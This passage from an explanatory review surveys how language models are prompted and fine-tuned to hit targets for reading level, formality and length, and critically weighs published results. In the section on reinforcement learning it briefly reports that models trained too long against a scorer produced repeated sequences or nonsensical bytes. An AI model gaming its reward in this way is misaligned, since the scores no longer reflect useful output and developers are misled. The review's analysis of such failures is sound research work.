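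GPT-4o had the most trouble with B1. When the prompt named only the level, the similarity was 0.96 at B2 but −0.22 at B1, because the essays meant for B1 were closer to B2. Adding grammatical guidance left the B1 figure at −0.23, and adding the word list instead lowered it to −0.56. The combined prompt raised it to 0.59, but similarity at B2 fell to 0.37.

These negative figures make the failure look larger than it was. B1 is near the middle of the scale, where a small change can move a feature from below average to above it and reverse the sign of its contribution. The reference essays average 180 words at B1, 233 at B2 and 193 across all six levels. A B1 essay of 200 words would therefore count as deviating in the wrong direction, though it is only 20 words too long. The study shows that GPT-4o's B1 essays were too hard, but the difference might be too small for a learner to notice.

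Of the 3,428 reference essays, 3,220 were synthetic, and the profiles for A1 and C2 contain no essays by real students. A close match may therefore partly show that GPT-4o writes like other machine-generated Arabic labelled with the same level.

### Rewriting text at a lower level

Simplifying an existing text is harder than writing a new one, because the model can't choose easier things to say. In *Let's Simplify Step by Step*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prompted small open-weight models to rewrite sentences from the top three CEFR levels at one of the bottom three. On one set of English sentences, Llama 3 8B reached the exact target 26 per cent of the time when rewriting in a single step. It came within one level 73 per cent of the time, but leaving every sentence unchanged would have done so 32 per cent of the time.

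Zhang and colleagues then split the task into smaller steps. To get from C2 to A1, the model rewrote the sentence at B2, then B1, A2 and finally A1, each time working from the previous version with the earlier steps still in its context. This raised the share of exact hits to 46 per cent and the share within one level to 93 per cent. In a variant with examples chosen to preserve meaning, the model hit the exact target 37 per cent of the time with the earlier steps in context and 22 per cent without them, which was no better than a single step.

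The same scorer helped select the examples and graded the results, so these figures may be too high. But experienced language teachers also rated 45 English outputs produced with the meaning-preserving examples, and they placed 62 per cent at the exact target level.

However, the rewritten sentences lost meaning. Raters scored each sentence's loss from 0 (little or nothing) to 2 (the main idea). For English sentences rewritten from C2 to A1, the average was 1.0 with a single step and 1.9 with several, although there were only about five sentences for each pair of levels. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a complicated thought may have no faithful version in A1 vocabulary. The raters also often disagreed about whether a sentence had kept its meaning.

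Larger and newer models also have trouble keeping to easy vocabulary. Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, gave excerpts from Wikipedia's featured articles to several models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt named a level and told the model to replace every word above it, apart from proper nouns and adjectives. The researchers then measured coverage, the share of content words at or below the target level.

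GPT-5.2 reached only 45.1 per cent coverage at A1 in English. The average across all models was 42.6 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent for the original articles. The models did worse in other languages. At the easiest Korean level, they raised average coverage from 19.5 to 29.8 per cent, and the gains in Japanese and Chinese were about as small. Jeong and colleagues cite research showing that learners need to know 95 to 98 per cent of the words in a text to read it fluently. That figure includes easy function words such as "the", which their coverage score excludes, but the gap is still very large.

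The test was also unusually demanding. The models had to keep the number and structure of the sentences and leave nothing out. A human editor would struggle to do that with an encyclopedia article and a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, so the 45.1 per cent result is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.2 would write an A1 story of its own. Jeong and colleagues also ran every model with reasoning off, so none could draft a version and check the words before answering. Newer models have since replaced the three named here, and they might do considerably better with reasoning on.

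### Dialogue as a control process

When a prompt fails to produce text at the target level, another prompt might have worked, or none might. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems through their inputs, distinguishes these cases. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied it to single tokens in *What's the Magic Word?*. They used an optimisation program to search for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a model produce a chosen next token after a passage from Wikipedia. They found one at least 97 per cent of the time for the actual next token, and at least 85 per cent of the time for the 75 tokens with the highest probability under the model. However, the prompts didn't have to make sense to a person, and the experiment tested control over a single token rather than a whole reply.

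Cheng and colleagues ask the same question about whole replies and ordinary requests. They describe a conversation as

$$x_t = \phi(x_{<t},\, u_{<t}), \qquad y_t = h(x_t)$$

Here *x*₀ is the opening of the conversation, *x*ₜ is the model's reply at turn *t*, and each *u* is a message from the user. The terms *x*₍<ₜ₎ and *u*₍<ₜ₎ stand for everything on each side of the conversation before that reply. The function φ stands for the model and *h* for the scorer, so *y*ₜ is the scored level of the reply. The reachable set contains every level that some series of user messages can produce from a given opening:

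$$R_t(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{some messages } u_{<t} \text{ give } y_t = y \,\}$$

The controllable set contains the levels reachable from nearly every opening. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at 90 per cent of openings and call a model fully controllable if this set covers the whole scale.

A model is well calibrated if it writes at the level the user requests. This is separate from being able to reach each level. For example, a model that writes at 0.5 when asked for 0.2, at 0.8 when asked for 0.5, and at 0.2 when asked for 0.8 can reach all three levels but never produces the one requested.

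### How many conversations are enough?

Nobody can try every possible message, so Cheng and colleagues work out how many random ones are enough. They divide the formality scale, which runs from 0 to 1, into *N* = 10 bins, and ignore any bin that comes up with a probability below *p* = 0.05. A single conversation misses a given remaining bin with a probability of at most 1 − *p*, so *m* independent conversations all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − *p*)ᵐ. As there are at most *N* such bins, the chance of missing at least one is no more than *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ. Keeping this below δ = 0.05 requires

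$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta / N)}{\log(1 - p)} = \frac{\log 0.005}{\log 0.95} \approx 103.3$$

or 104 conversations. (*m* must also be at least *N*, which it easily is here.) If a level has still not appeared after that many, a researcher can be 95 per cent confident that it is out of reach or very rare.

The bound is conservative because it makes no assumptions about how the model works. When Cheng and colleagues checked it on one of Google's Gemma models, about 40 conversations were enough. But 104 conversations cover only one opening, and the researchers' settings for the controllable set require at least 57 openings, each with its own batch of conversations.

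The guarantee also applies only to the kind of request the researchers sampled. A level that never appears in response to "Generate a story that is 30% formal" might appear if the user asks for a text message to a friend.

### What happened when the models were asked for a formality

Cheng and colleagues tested three small open-weight models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. They asked for text at random percentages of formality, either with no examples or with five examples spread across the scale. If a reply missed the target, the next message told the model whether it had been too formal or too informal, and gave the requested score and the actual one. Each conversation could run for up to five turns.

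Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable even after five turns, and all three leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen and Gemma were fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM still wasn't. Qwen was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09. Examples in a single turn helped Qwen and Gemma more than four rounds of feedback without examples, but the feedback helped SmolLM more.

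Qwen often succeeded by imitating an example. Asked for 25.65 per cent, it adapted the 25 per cent example, "Wow I'm so tired", into "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27. After feedback it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today" and scored 25.24. That accuracy is impressive, but it depends on having an example close to the target. The "stories" in these conversations were also usually one sentence long, which may have helped, since changing a word or two was enough to move the score.

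Feedback didn't always help. The models often overshot, going from too informal to too formal or the other way round. In one conversation, Qwen was aiming for 96.31 per cent formality and got stuck on variations of "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once." It changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", then back again, and the score stayed between 99.62 and 99.64. The miss was well within the 10-point tolerance the study allows when judging whether a level is reachable, but Qwen failed to make the text slightly less formal even though it had been told exactly how far off it was.

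Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, this time without examples in the prompt. Controllability kept rising with size, but calibration improved most between the two smallest models and levelled off somewhere between 4 and 8 billion weights. The largest model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Cheng and colleagues point out that choosing a formality at random would give an average error of 0.33. Always writing at 0.5 would give 0.25, so by this measure a user gained nothing by asking the largest model for a particular formality, even though its output followed the requests to some extent.

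### Other targets

Results on one attribute did not reliably predict results on another. Cheng and colleagues also asked for strings of 1 to 10 characters, for odd or even numbers, and for sentences with a given average word length. With five examples and five turns, Gemma could be steered to 80 per cent of the string lengths. Qwen was perfect at odd and even numbers. Gemma had been fully controllable on formality, but there were more than a few openings from which it could not reliably produce both odd and even numbers.

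Average word length was the hardest target. The controllable set covered 61 per cent of the range for Gemma, 18 per cent for SmolLM and 7 per cent for Qwen. Qwen tended to produce stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat", whatever word length the user requested.

All the models did worst when asked for long words, which may be partly because of the prompt. Four of its five examples average between 3 and 4 letters per word, and none average between 4 and 9. The only example with long words, "Stop redistribution!", is labeled 10 but averages 9.

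If a model consistently overshoots or undershoots the target, asking for a lower or higher level can correct the bias, but only if the model responds the same way across conversations. When the target was average word length, the relation between the requested number and the result varied widely with the opening of the conversation, so a correction worked out in one chat could easily fail in another.

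## How models are trained to follow a numerical target

Developers can score ordinary text, label it with the scores, such as "formality 0.6", and train the model on the labelled text. Ordinary text rarely comes with these labels, but developers need only a scorer and a collection of text to add them, so nobody has to write passages at a set level.

### Labelling by measurement

The developer starts with existing requests and responses, such as questions to a chatbot and its answers. A program scores each response and adds the score to the request. The developer then fine-tunes the model to produce the response when given the request and the score.

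Suppose one question in the collection is "Why is it dark at night?" and the answer is "The sun is on the other side of the Earth. Its light cannot reach us." The answer has 15 words, 2 sentences and 17 syllables, which gives it a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 0.7. The program changes the question to "Why is it dark at night? [grade: 0.7]" and leaves the answer unchanged. The same question might appear elsewhere in the collection with the answer "The Earth's rotation has carried this side of the planet into its own shadow." That answer has a grade of 6.7, so the program adds the tag [grade: 6.7] to this copy of the question.

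Both answers begin with "The", so they first differ at the second word. Say the model gives "sun" a probability of 0.2 after the 0.7 tag. The training loss for that word is −log 0.2, or 1.61. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and if the probability rises to 0.3, the loss falls to 1.20. In the other example, training makes "Earth's" more likely after the 6.7 tag. The low-tagged answers cover thousands of subjects, so easy language is the main thing the model can learn to associate with a low tag.

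Nguyen, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Objective Linguistic Control of Large Language Models*, write the loss over a whole dataset as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{|y_i|}\log p_\theta\big(y_{i,k}\mid x_i,\, f(y_i),\, y_{i,<k}\big)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a request, *y*ᵢ is its response, *y*ᵢ,ₖ is the *k*-th token of that response, and *f*(*y*ᵢ) is the measured value. Without *f*(*y*ᵢ), this would be the ordinary loss for fine-tuning on examples.

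When a training text is labelled with its measured level, the label always agrees with the scorer. It may not agree if a developer asks a model for an A2 text and labels whatever comes back as A2. Malik and colleagues labelled GPT-4's stories this way. Their fine-tuned models responded to the level token, but the levels of the output didn't match the scorer's. They corrected this with reinforcement learning, though relabelling the 2,000 stories with their measured levels would have been a simpler thing to try first.

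### From control codes to measured labels

Researchers were putting labels in models' input before today's chatbots existed. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion weights on 140 gigabytes of text, and marked every passage with a control code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Horror or Reviews. Given the opening "A knife", the model described a stabbing when the code was Horror, but when the code was Reviews it continued "is a tool and this one does the job well" and added a rating of 4.0.

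These codes took almost no work to assign, because the researchers already knew where each text came from and customers had already supplied the star ratings. A user could put a rating after the Reviews code to choose how favourable the review should be. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) puts the number of codes at around 50 and describes a test that used high and low ratings in this way to get positive and negative text from CTRL.

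A star rating is a numerical target, but most text has no rating. In *Controlled Language Generation for Language Learning Items*, Stowe, Ghosh and Zhao (2022) used an automatic CEFR predictor to label every training sentence, and used the label as a control code. Their model receives a few words, such as "dog", "chase" and "cat", and writes a sentence containing them.

Stowe and colleagues tested only A1 and C2, and nearly all of the effect was at C2. Sentences averaged 15.3 words at C2 and 11.6 at A1, compared with 12.1 for a version trained without levels. The C2 sentences were still far shorter than the C2 training examples, which averaged 25.1 words. The model also performed worse at its main task when set to C2, using all the words it was given in only 40 per cent of its sentences, compared with 51 per cent for the version without levels.

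The labels were probably rough, because the predictor was built for whole documents but was used on single sentences. One of the A1 outputs was "A girl in black clothes is playing with a toy lawn mower." The sentence is short and grammatically simple, but few beginners know "lawn mower".

### Fourteen controls at once

Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to fourteen measurements and named it MCTune, for multi-control tuning. Eight of the measurements are counts of the total and distinct words, nouns, verbs and adjectives. Four are ratios that describe how varied the vocabulary is. The other two are the Flesch reading ease score, where a higher score means easier text, and the reading time, which is the word count divided by 240.

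For each training example, a program picks one to five of these controls at random and writes their values after the request, as in "[t_word: 54] [n_verb: 9]". The system prompt explains the abbreviations. The random choice prepares the model for users who care about only one or two properties. The model also seems to generalise to more controls than it saw in training, since the error stayed roughly level when Nguyen and colleagues set more than five at once.

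They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, on 45,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4. To set targets for the test, they measured the reference answers to 2,000 further instructions and shifted the measurements slightly. The baseline was the same Llama model fine-tuned on the same answers without tags, and it received the tags only in the test prompts. This is a good comparison because it isolates what the tags add to training.

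| Control | Llama 2, trained without tags | Llama 2, trained with tags | GPT-4, prompted with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Number of nouns | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Number of different words | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Flesch reading ease | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Average of all fourteen | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The figures are average errors on a scale that Nguyen and colleagues set separately for each control, with 1 marking an unusually large error. They are useful for comparing methods, but 0.18 doesn't mean a response was 18 per cent too long. The tags cut the error by about two-fifths on word count but by less than a tenth on reading ease, the control closest to difficulty.

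The result for GPT-4 is harder to interpret because all the targets were close to the measurements of the reference answers, and both Llama models had learned from 45,000 answers of the same kind. A Llama model that ignored the tags and wrote a typical answer would still have been fairly near the target. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about GPT-3.5, which also did worse than the Llama baseline. With Mistral 7B as the starting model, the tags lowered the average error only from 0.39 to 0.36.

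The controls worked as approximate targets. When asked to define inflation in 54 words with 9 verbs, 8 of them different, the model wrote 56 words and got both verb counts right. When the target was 109 words, it wrote 113. The longer answer also included the false claim that raising prices on purpose "is called deflation".

Nguyen and colleagues say that training with tags improves the quality of responses. In a standard test of open-ended questions, GPT-4 Turbo gave the tagged model higher marks in most categories. But when it compared the two models' answers directly, the tagged model won only 51.25 per cent of the time, so it is safer to conclude that the tags did no noticeable harm. In another test, quality fell slightly when the targets were further from the reference answers.

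### Writing the missing levels

A model can't learn to write at a particular level from existing text that contains few examples of it. This is a serious problem for beginners' language, which is scarce in ordinary web text.

To create training data, Xu and colleagues took about 18,000 conversations from a tutoring app and had a larger model, Qwen-plus, write the next reply at each of the six CEFR levels. They then labelled each reply with its eleven measured features instead of the level they had asked for. This gave them about 100,000 examples, with easy and hard replies to the same conversation. The model trained on the measured labels had a wider control range and a smaller spread than one trained with CEFR descriptions as labels.

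A teacher would not want to type in eleven numbers. Xu and colleagues therefore use a single setting, *t*, between 0 and 1, and work backwards through the formula for Dilaprix to find a value for each feature:

$$x_i = \alpha_i + t\,(\beta_i - \alpha_i)$$

where α and β are again the 5th and 95th percentiles in textbook dialogues. If those were 6 and 36 words, *t* = 0.2 would ask for a reply of 12 words. For the three features that are higher in easier text, the value is βᵢ − *t*(βᵢ − αᵢ).

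### Learning from replies at the wrong level

In imitation training, the model sees only examples of what to write after a tag, not what to avoid. Making "sun" more likely after the 0.7 tag must make something else less likely, but the loss is the same whether that is "Earth's" or a word the model would rarely have used anyway.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same request. To control a level, the developer pairs a response at the target level, *y*⁺, with one at the wrong level, *y*⁻. The standard loss for one pair, with the target *t* added to the request *x*, is

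$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x,t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,t)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x,t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,t)}\right)$$

Here *p*_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β (not the percentile above) sets how strongly training holds the model to the copy. At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right reply and halves that of the wrong one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

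In the example about the night, the answer with the sun is *y*⁺ after the 0.7 tag and *y*⁻ after the 6.7 tag. A model that preferred the same answer after both tags would get one of the two pairs wrong, so a model must use the tag to get both right.

Xu and colleagues built 30,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Some rejected replies fitted the conversation but had the wrong linguistic features. Others had the right features but didn't fit the conversation or failed to carry out a task such as asking Anna whether she can ride a bike. Without the second kind, a model could learn to hit the target level by leaving out whatever was hard to say.

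Developers can build preference pairs for length in the same way. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) describes a method called Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning, which automatically ranks a response that breaks the length limit below the other response in its pair.

### Rewarding the model for hitting the target

Both imitation and this form of DPO use a fixed set of texts. Reinforcement learning scores what the model itself writes. If *s*(*y*) is the level that the scorer gives to a text, the aim is to maximise

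$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,t)}\big[-(s(y)-t)^2\big]$$

which is the negative of the average control error. Malik and colleagues used this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

This stage corrects a weakness of imitation, which trains the model to predict somebody else's text word by word. A model can do that well and still produce whole texts that are half a level too hard. The reward also comes directly from the scorer, so it no longer matters if GPT-4's A2 texts didn't match the scorer's A2 level. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, this stage roughly halved the control error of the fine-tuned Llama 2 model.

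The scorer can only grade finished text, so the algorithm has to work by trial and error. In a common variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to one request, and each response gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

where *R*ᵢ is its reward and sd is the standard deviation. Suppose the target is A2, or 2, and four stories score 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Their rewards are 0, −0.25, −1 and −2.25, with a mean of −0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.875. The advantages are 1, 0.71, −0.14 and −1.57. The update makes the first two stories more probable and the other two less probable, with the largest push against the last.

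This reward does not require the text to make sense. Malik and colleagues found PPO highly unstable, and when they trained for too long, the model produced repeated sequences or nonsensical bytes.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always beat imitation either. Nguyen and colleagues tried it with a reward based on the average error over the chosen controls, and it did worse than MCTune on all fourteen. Its error on reading ease was 0.83, compared with 0.34 for the baseline. The scaling of the reward may explain the reading ease result, though this is only a guess. They divided each control's error by that control's full range in the training data. Reading ease has no lower limit, so a few very low scores could have stretched its range so much that ordinary misses barely lowered the reward.

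### Training to a word count

Length is a useful test of these methods because a program can count words almost perfectly. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained four small models on 8,732 requests for between 10 and 4,000 words. They got the targets by measurement, rewriting each existing request to ask for the exact length of its existing answer. For reinforcement learning, the reward was

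$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|L - c|}{c}\right)$$

where *L* is the length of the response and *c* is the target. For a target of 100 words, a response of 80 or 120 words earns 0.8, and one of 200 words or more earns nothing.

The table gives the average miss, in words, on a test of short targets, mostly under 500 words.

| Model | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
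| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.8 | 45.4 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0 | 47.8 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.8 | 48.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 | 54.4 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

Training all four models to imitate correctly labelled examples made them worse, which is the strongest evidence against relying on labelling by measurement alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the long answers outweighed the short ones in training, because the loss is summed over tokens. This is plausible because the answers of more than 1,000 words, though fewer, contain at least five times as many words in total as those of 100 words or fewer. Their other explanation is that imitation has no negative examples.

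The result doesn't directly contradict MCTune's. Nguyen and colleagues compared two models trained on the same answers, one with tags and one without, so any damage from the answers would have affected both. Zhang and colleagues compared their trained models with finished chat models and didn't train a version on the same answers without the length labels, so the damage may have come from the answers rather than the labels.

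LARFT adds a counting exercise to reinforcement learning. After writing a response, the model must also state how many words it contains, and a program supplies the right number. Even a response that missed its target by a long way can be used for this exercise, because the program's count is still correct. Models trained only on the exercise followed length instructions about as well as before, but reinforcement learning worked better when it started from these models. Combining the two cut Qwen2.5 7B's average miss on a broader test from 31 per cent of the target to 11 per cent, while reinforcement learning alone cut it to 17 per cent.

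Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the length of a response from the model's internal state at the first word. The prediction worked best for the LARFT model, and they conclude that it plans the length in advance. But the prompt contains the target, so a model that usually hits its target would give the same result if its internal state merely held that number.

Developers can also train a model to keep to a length limit that the user doesn't choose. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a token budget during training and subtracts a penalty for length from the reward, adjusting the size of the penalty as training goes on. The resulting models for mathematical problems produced outputs less than half as long, with the same or better accuracy.

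### Settings in commercial models

Some commercial models have a reasoning effort setting that resembles a control code. OpenAI describes it in its programming reference as constraining effort and lists its named values, including "none", "minimal" and "low". In a code example from Microsoft, the developer chooses "low", "medium" or "high" in a field separate from the messages.

These descriptions explain how to use the setting, but not how it works. The company could have trained the model to respond to a hidden code, or software could add an instruction to the prompt or cut the reasoning off at a limit. The documentation is therefore not evidence that reasoning effort is a trained control like MCTune's. The setting also has a few named levels for the amount of reasoning, rather than a number for a property of the text.

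### How much data, and of what kind

The published datasets vary in size by more than a hundredfold.

| Study | Source of the texts | Label | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowe and colleagues | Captions, stories, books and a sentence database | Predicted CEFR level | About 260,000 sentences |
| Malik and colleagues | GPT-4 | Requested CEFR level | 2,000 stories |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-4, or ChatGPT in a second experiment | One to five of fourteen measurements | 45,000 or 40,000 answers |
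| Xu and colleagues | Qwen-plus | Eleven measurements | About 100,000 replies |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Word count | 8,732 answers |

The sizes of the training sets probably reflect how easily each team could get text more than how much a model needs. Labels are easy to produce with a scorer, but suitable text may be harder to get. Zhang and colleagues started with more than 1.5 million examples and discarded over 99 per cent of them, including code, multiple-choice questions and poems, for which a target length makes little sense.

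### Targets that contradict one another

A user who sets several controls can easily ask for something impossible, such as a ten-word reply with twelve nouns. Nguyen and colleagues use simple rules to keep such requests out of their tests. For example, the number of different words can't exceed the total number of words, and reading ease can't exceed 121.22, the score of a sentence with a single one-syllable word.

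Other contradictions are harder to spot. Xu and colleagues' prompts contain both the Flesch reading ease and the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which are different weightings of the same two averages, words per sentence and syllables per word, so fixing both scores also fixes both averages. A reading ease of 100 and a grade of 6 both look reasonable, but together they require an average of 27 words per sentence and 0.94 syllables per word, and no English word has less than one syllable.

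A target can also conflict with the task. For example, a tutor may have to choose between finishing its question and staying within its word limit. This may be why Xu and colleagues got slightly better results when they removed length from the controls.

### Faults in the labels

The trained model learns whatever the scorer measures. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, the target in the prompt is six words, and the correct response is "The brown fox jumped quickly." This has five words, but their software counts the full stop as a sixth. In Xu and colleagues' example, a 15-word reply is labelled 18 because the count includes its three punctuation marks, although the prompt presents the number as a word count. The two Flesch scores in the same prompt are based on 15 words.

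A test that uses the same software won't reveal the mistake, because the software counts the same extra "words" in the model's output as in the training examples. A user who needs exactly six words will notice the mistake. Faults in a trained difficulty scorer, such as underrating idioms, are harder to spot.

### Adding another attribute

A developer who has trained a model on difficulty tags and later wants to add a formality tag must score the texts for formality and retrain the model. The scoring takes little effort, but the texts may not vary much in formality. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) similarly criticizes trained length control for typically handling only one kind of limit, such as words but not sentences. Its method gives the model feedback on the text's length as it writes, and can work without special fine-tuning.

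A carefully designed prompt may be enough to make a model write to an exact length. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports about 99 per cent compliance without any training, far better than with ordinary requests. This approach is less suited to reading difficulty, because a model can't keep a simple running count of it as it writes.

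## Direct comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model usually gets closer to a target level than the same model does with a prompt alone. It is less clear whether a small fine-tuned model also beats a larger prompted one, because most published comparisons change the model, the prompt and the control signal at the same time.

### Stories at six levels

Malik and colleagues compared the two methods on short stories. They took 50 plot summaries from TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and drew target levels at random from the six CEFR levels. Each model had to write three to five paragraphs that followed the plot at the target level. They tried a plain request and six prompts about level on GPT-4 and two open-weight 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives the average control error.

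| What the prompt contained | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot only | 3.66 | 3.23 | 3.89 |
| Name of the target level | 0.57 | 2.76 | 1.68 |
| Description of the target level | 0.39 | 1.84 | 1.20 |
| Description and example of the target level | 0.39 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
| Descriptions of all six levels | 0.34 | 1.67 | 1.31 |
| Descriptions of all six, example of the target | 0.28 | 1.53 | 1.19 |
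| Descriptions and examples of all six | 0.30 | 1.86 | 1.58 |

Naming the target level in the prompt removed 84 per cent of GPT-4's error, and the best prompt halved the remaining error. The longest prompt was no better for GPT-4 and made both small models worse.

The small models did badly with every prompt. When the prompt gave only the name of the level, Llama 2's error was barely below 2.92, the error of a model that always writes at the middle of the scale, whatever the target. Even with the best prompt, its text was typically more than one level off target.

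Malik and colleagues then fine-tuned both small models on GPT-4's 2,000 stories. This cut Llama 2's error to 0.81 and Mistral's to 0.69, a little over half of each model's error with its best prompt. Reinforcement learning brought Llama 2's error down to 0.39, and they named the resulting model CaLM. Keeping the best of three CaLM stories reduced the error to 0.15.

The paper describes CaLM as equal to GPT-4. CaLM's error of 0.39 matches GPT-4's with the prompt that produced the training stories, but GPT-4's error was only 0.28 with its best prompt. Best-of-N sampling lowered CaLM's error to 0.15, but it would improve GPT-4's result too, so comparing 0.15 with 0.28 isn't fair either.

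The comparison also favoured CaLM because the same scorer supplied its training reward, picked the best of the three stories and graded the result, while GPT-4 got no feedback from the scorer. On texts graded by people, this scorer's typical error was about three-quarters of a level, or 0.58 when squared. CaLM's error of 0.15 is therefore good evidence that its stories get scores close to the target, but weaker evidence that a teacher would put them at the right level. Readers might not notice the improvement, since the researchers estimate that people don't notice errors below about 0.25.

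None of this affects the result for ordinary fine-tuning. That stage didn't use the scorer, so Llama 2's fall from 1.53 to 0.81 can't come from learning the scorer's quirks.

The reinforcement learning result looks less dependable. Reinforcement learning lowered Mistral's error only from 0.69 to 0.60, barely more than the statistical noise, and the training was unstable. A team repeating the experiment with another model might get a small gain like Mistral's rather than a large one like Llama 2's.

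### What each story costs

The better argument for CaLM is that it uses less compute. Malik and colleagues estimate a method's compute by multiplying the number of tokens by the number of weights in the model. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so they assume it has at least as many weights as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On that assumption, each token from GPT-4 takes at least 25 times as much compute as a token from a model with 7 billion weights.

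CaLM's prompt is also much shorter, at 110 tokens against 935 for GPT-4's best prompt. Together, the two differences make GPT-4 more than 200 times as expensive. On these figures, drawing more stories from CaLM is always a cheaper way to reach a given control error than using GPT-4.

The factor of 200 is probably too high. The token counts seem to leave out the story, which at three to five paragraphs would be longer than CaLM's whole prompt. If a story takes 300 tokens, the ratio falls to about 75. The estimate also leaves out training and assumes that a model uses all its weights for every token, which many large models don't do. A teacher who needs a few dozen stories would probably spend less with a prompt, while a company serving millions of learners could recover the cost of training quickly.

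Thirteen volunteers rated CaLM's stories almost as highly as GPT-4's, without knowing which model had written them. CaLM got 4.7 out of 5 for following the plot and 4.3 for the quality of its English, compared with 4.8 and 4.6 for GPT-4. The gap in English is about twice its margin of error, so it is probably real, but the raters disagreed more about the English than about the plot.

### Replies in a tutoring app

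Xu and colleagues compared the methods on conversation practice for schoolchildren. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on their roughly 100,000 replies from Qwen-plus, a larger model. They tested the models on 900 conversations covering 300 topics that were not in the training data. In each conversation, each model wrote one reply that had to respond naturally to the learner and carry out a set task.

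Another large model, Qwen-max, classified each reply as a success or a failure. It seems reliable, since it was correct on 97.7 per cent of 738 replies with known answers. Xu and colleagues measured difficulty with Dilaprix.

The study tested three ways of controlling the level: prompting Qwen-plus with CEFR levels and a few examples, fine-tuning the small models with CEFR descriptions as the control signal, and fine-tuning the small models with numerical targets for the eleven features in Dilaprix. The models in the third group were then trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The spread and success figures in the table are averages over six settings.

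| Model and control signal | Lowest and highest average difficulty | Spread | Successful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-plus, prompted with CEFR levels | 0.224 to 0.685 | 0.153 | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned with CEFR levels | 0.210 to 0.679 | 0.155 | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with CEFR levels | 0.211 to 0.673 | 0.155 | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned with numbers | 0.099 to 0.840 | 0.093 | 93.5% |
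| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with numbers | 0.096 to 0.834 | 0.097 | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, numbers and DPO | 0.073 to 0.883 | 0.084 | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, numbers and DPO | 0.080 to 0.846 | 0.086 | 95.1% |

Xu and colleagues' conclusion that their trained models are more flexible and more stable than a prompted one is true only of the models trained with numbers. The models trained with CEFR levels had the same control range and spread as prompted Qwen-plus, so fine-tuning by itself improved neither.

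These models matched Qwen-plus closely, as one would expect from models trained on its replies. Their average difficulty was within 0.015 of Qwen-plus's at all six levels. They even reproduced a fault in Qwen-plus, whose A1 and A2 replies are almost equally hard, at 0.224 and 0.231. Getting a large model's control from a small model is still useful, but the control is no better than the large model's.

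Fine-tuning with CEFR levels raised the success rate. Nearly half of the gain came from C2, where only 79 per cent of Qwen-plus's replies succeeded, but few schoolchildren practising textbook dialogues will need that level.

### Where the smaller spread came from

Most of the fall in spread came with the switch from CEFR levels to numbers. For Qwen2.5, spread fell from 0.155 to 0.093 with that switch, and then to 0.084 with DPO.

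Part of this fall comes from the index itself. Dilaprix can't go below 0 or above 1, so scores bunch near the ends of the scale, and the models trained with numbers had more settings there. It is fairer to compare replies of similar difficulty. When asked for B1, the CEFR-trained Qwen2.5 averaged 0.379 with a spread of 0.154. At the setting of 0.4, the version trained with numbers and DPO averaged 0.361 with a spread of 0.094, which is 39 per cent smaller. Among easy replies, averaging about 0.2, the spread was 30 per cent smaller. The improvement is real, but for easier replies it is smaller than the 46 per cent fall in the averages.

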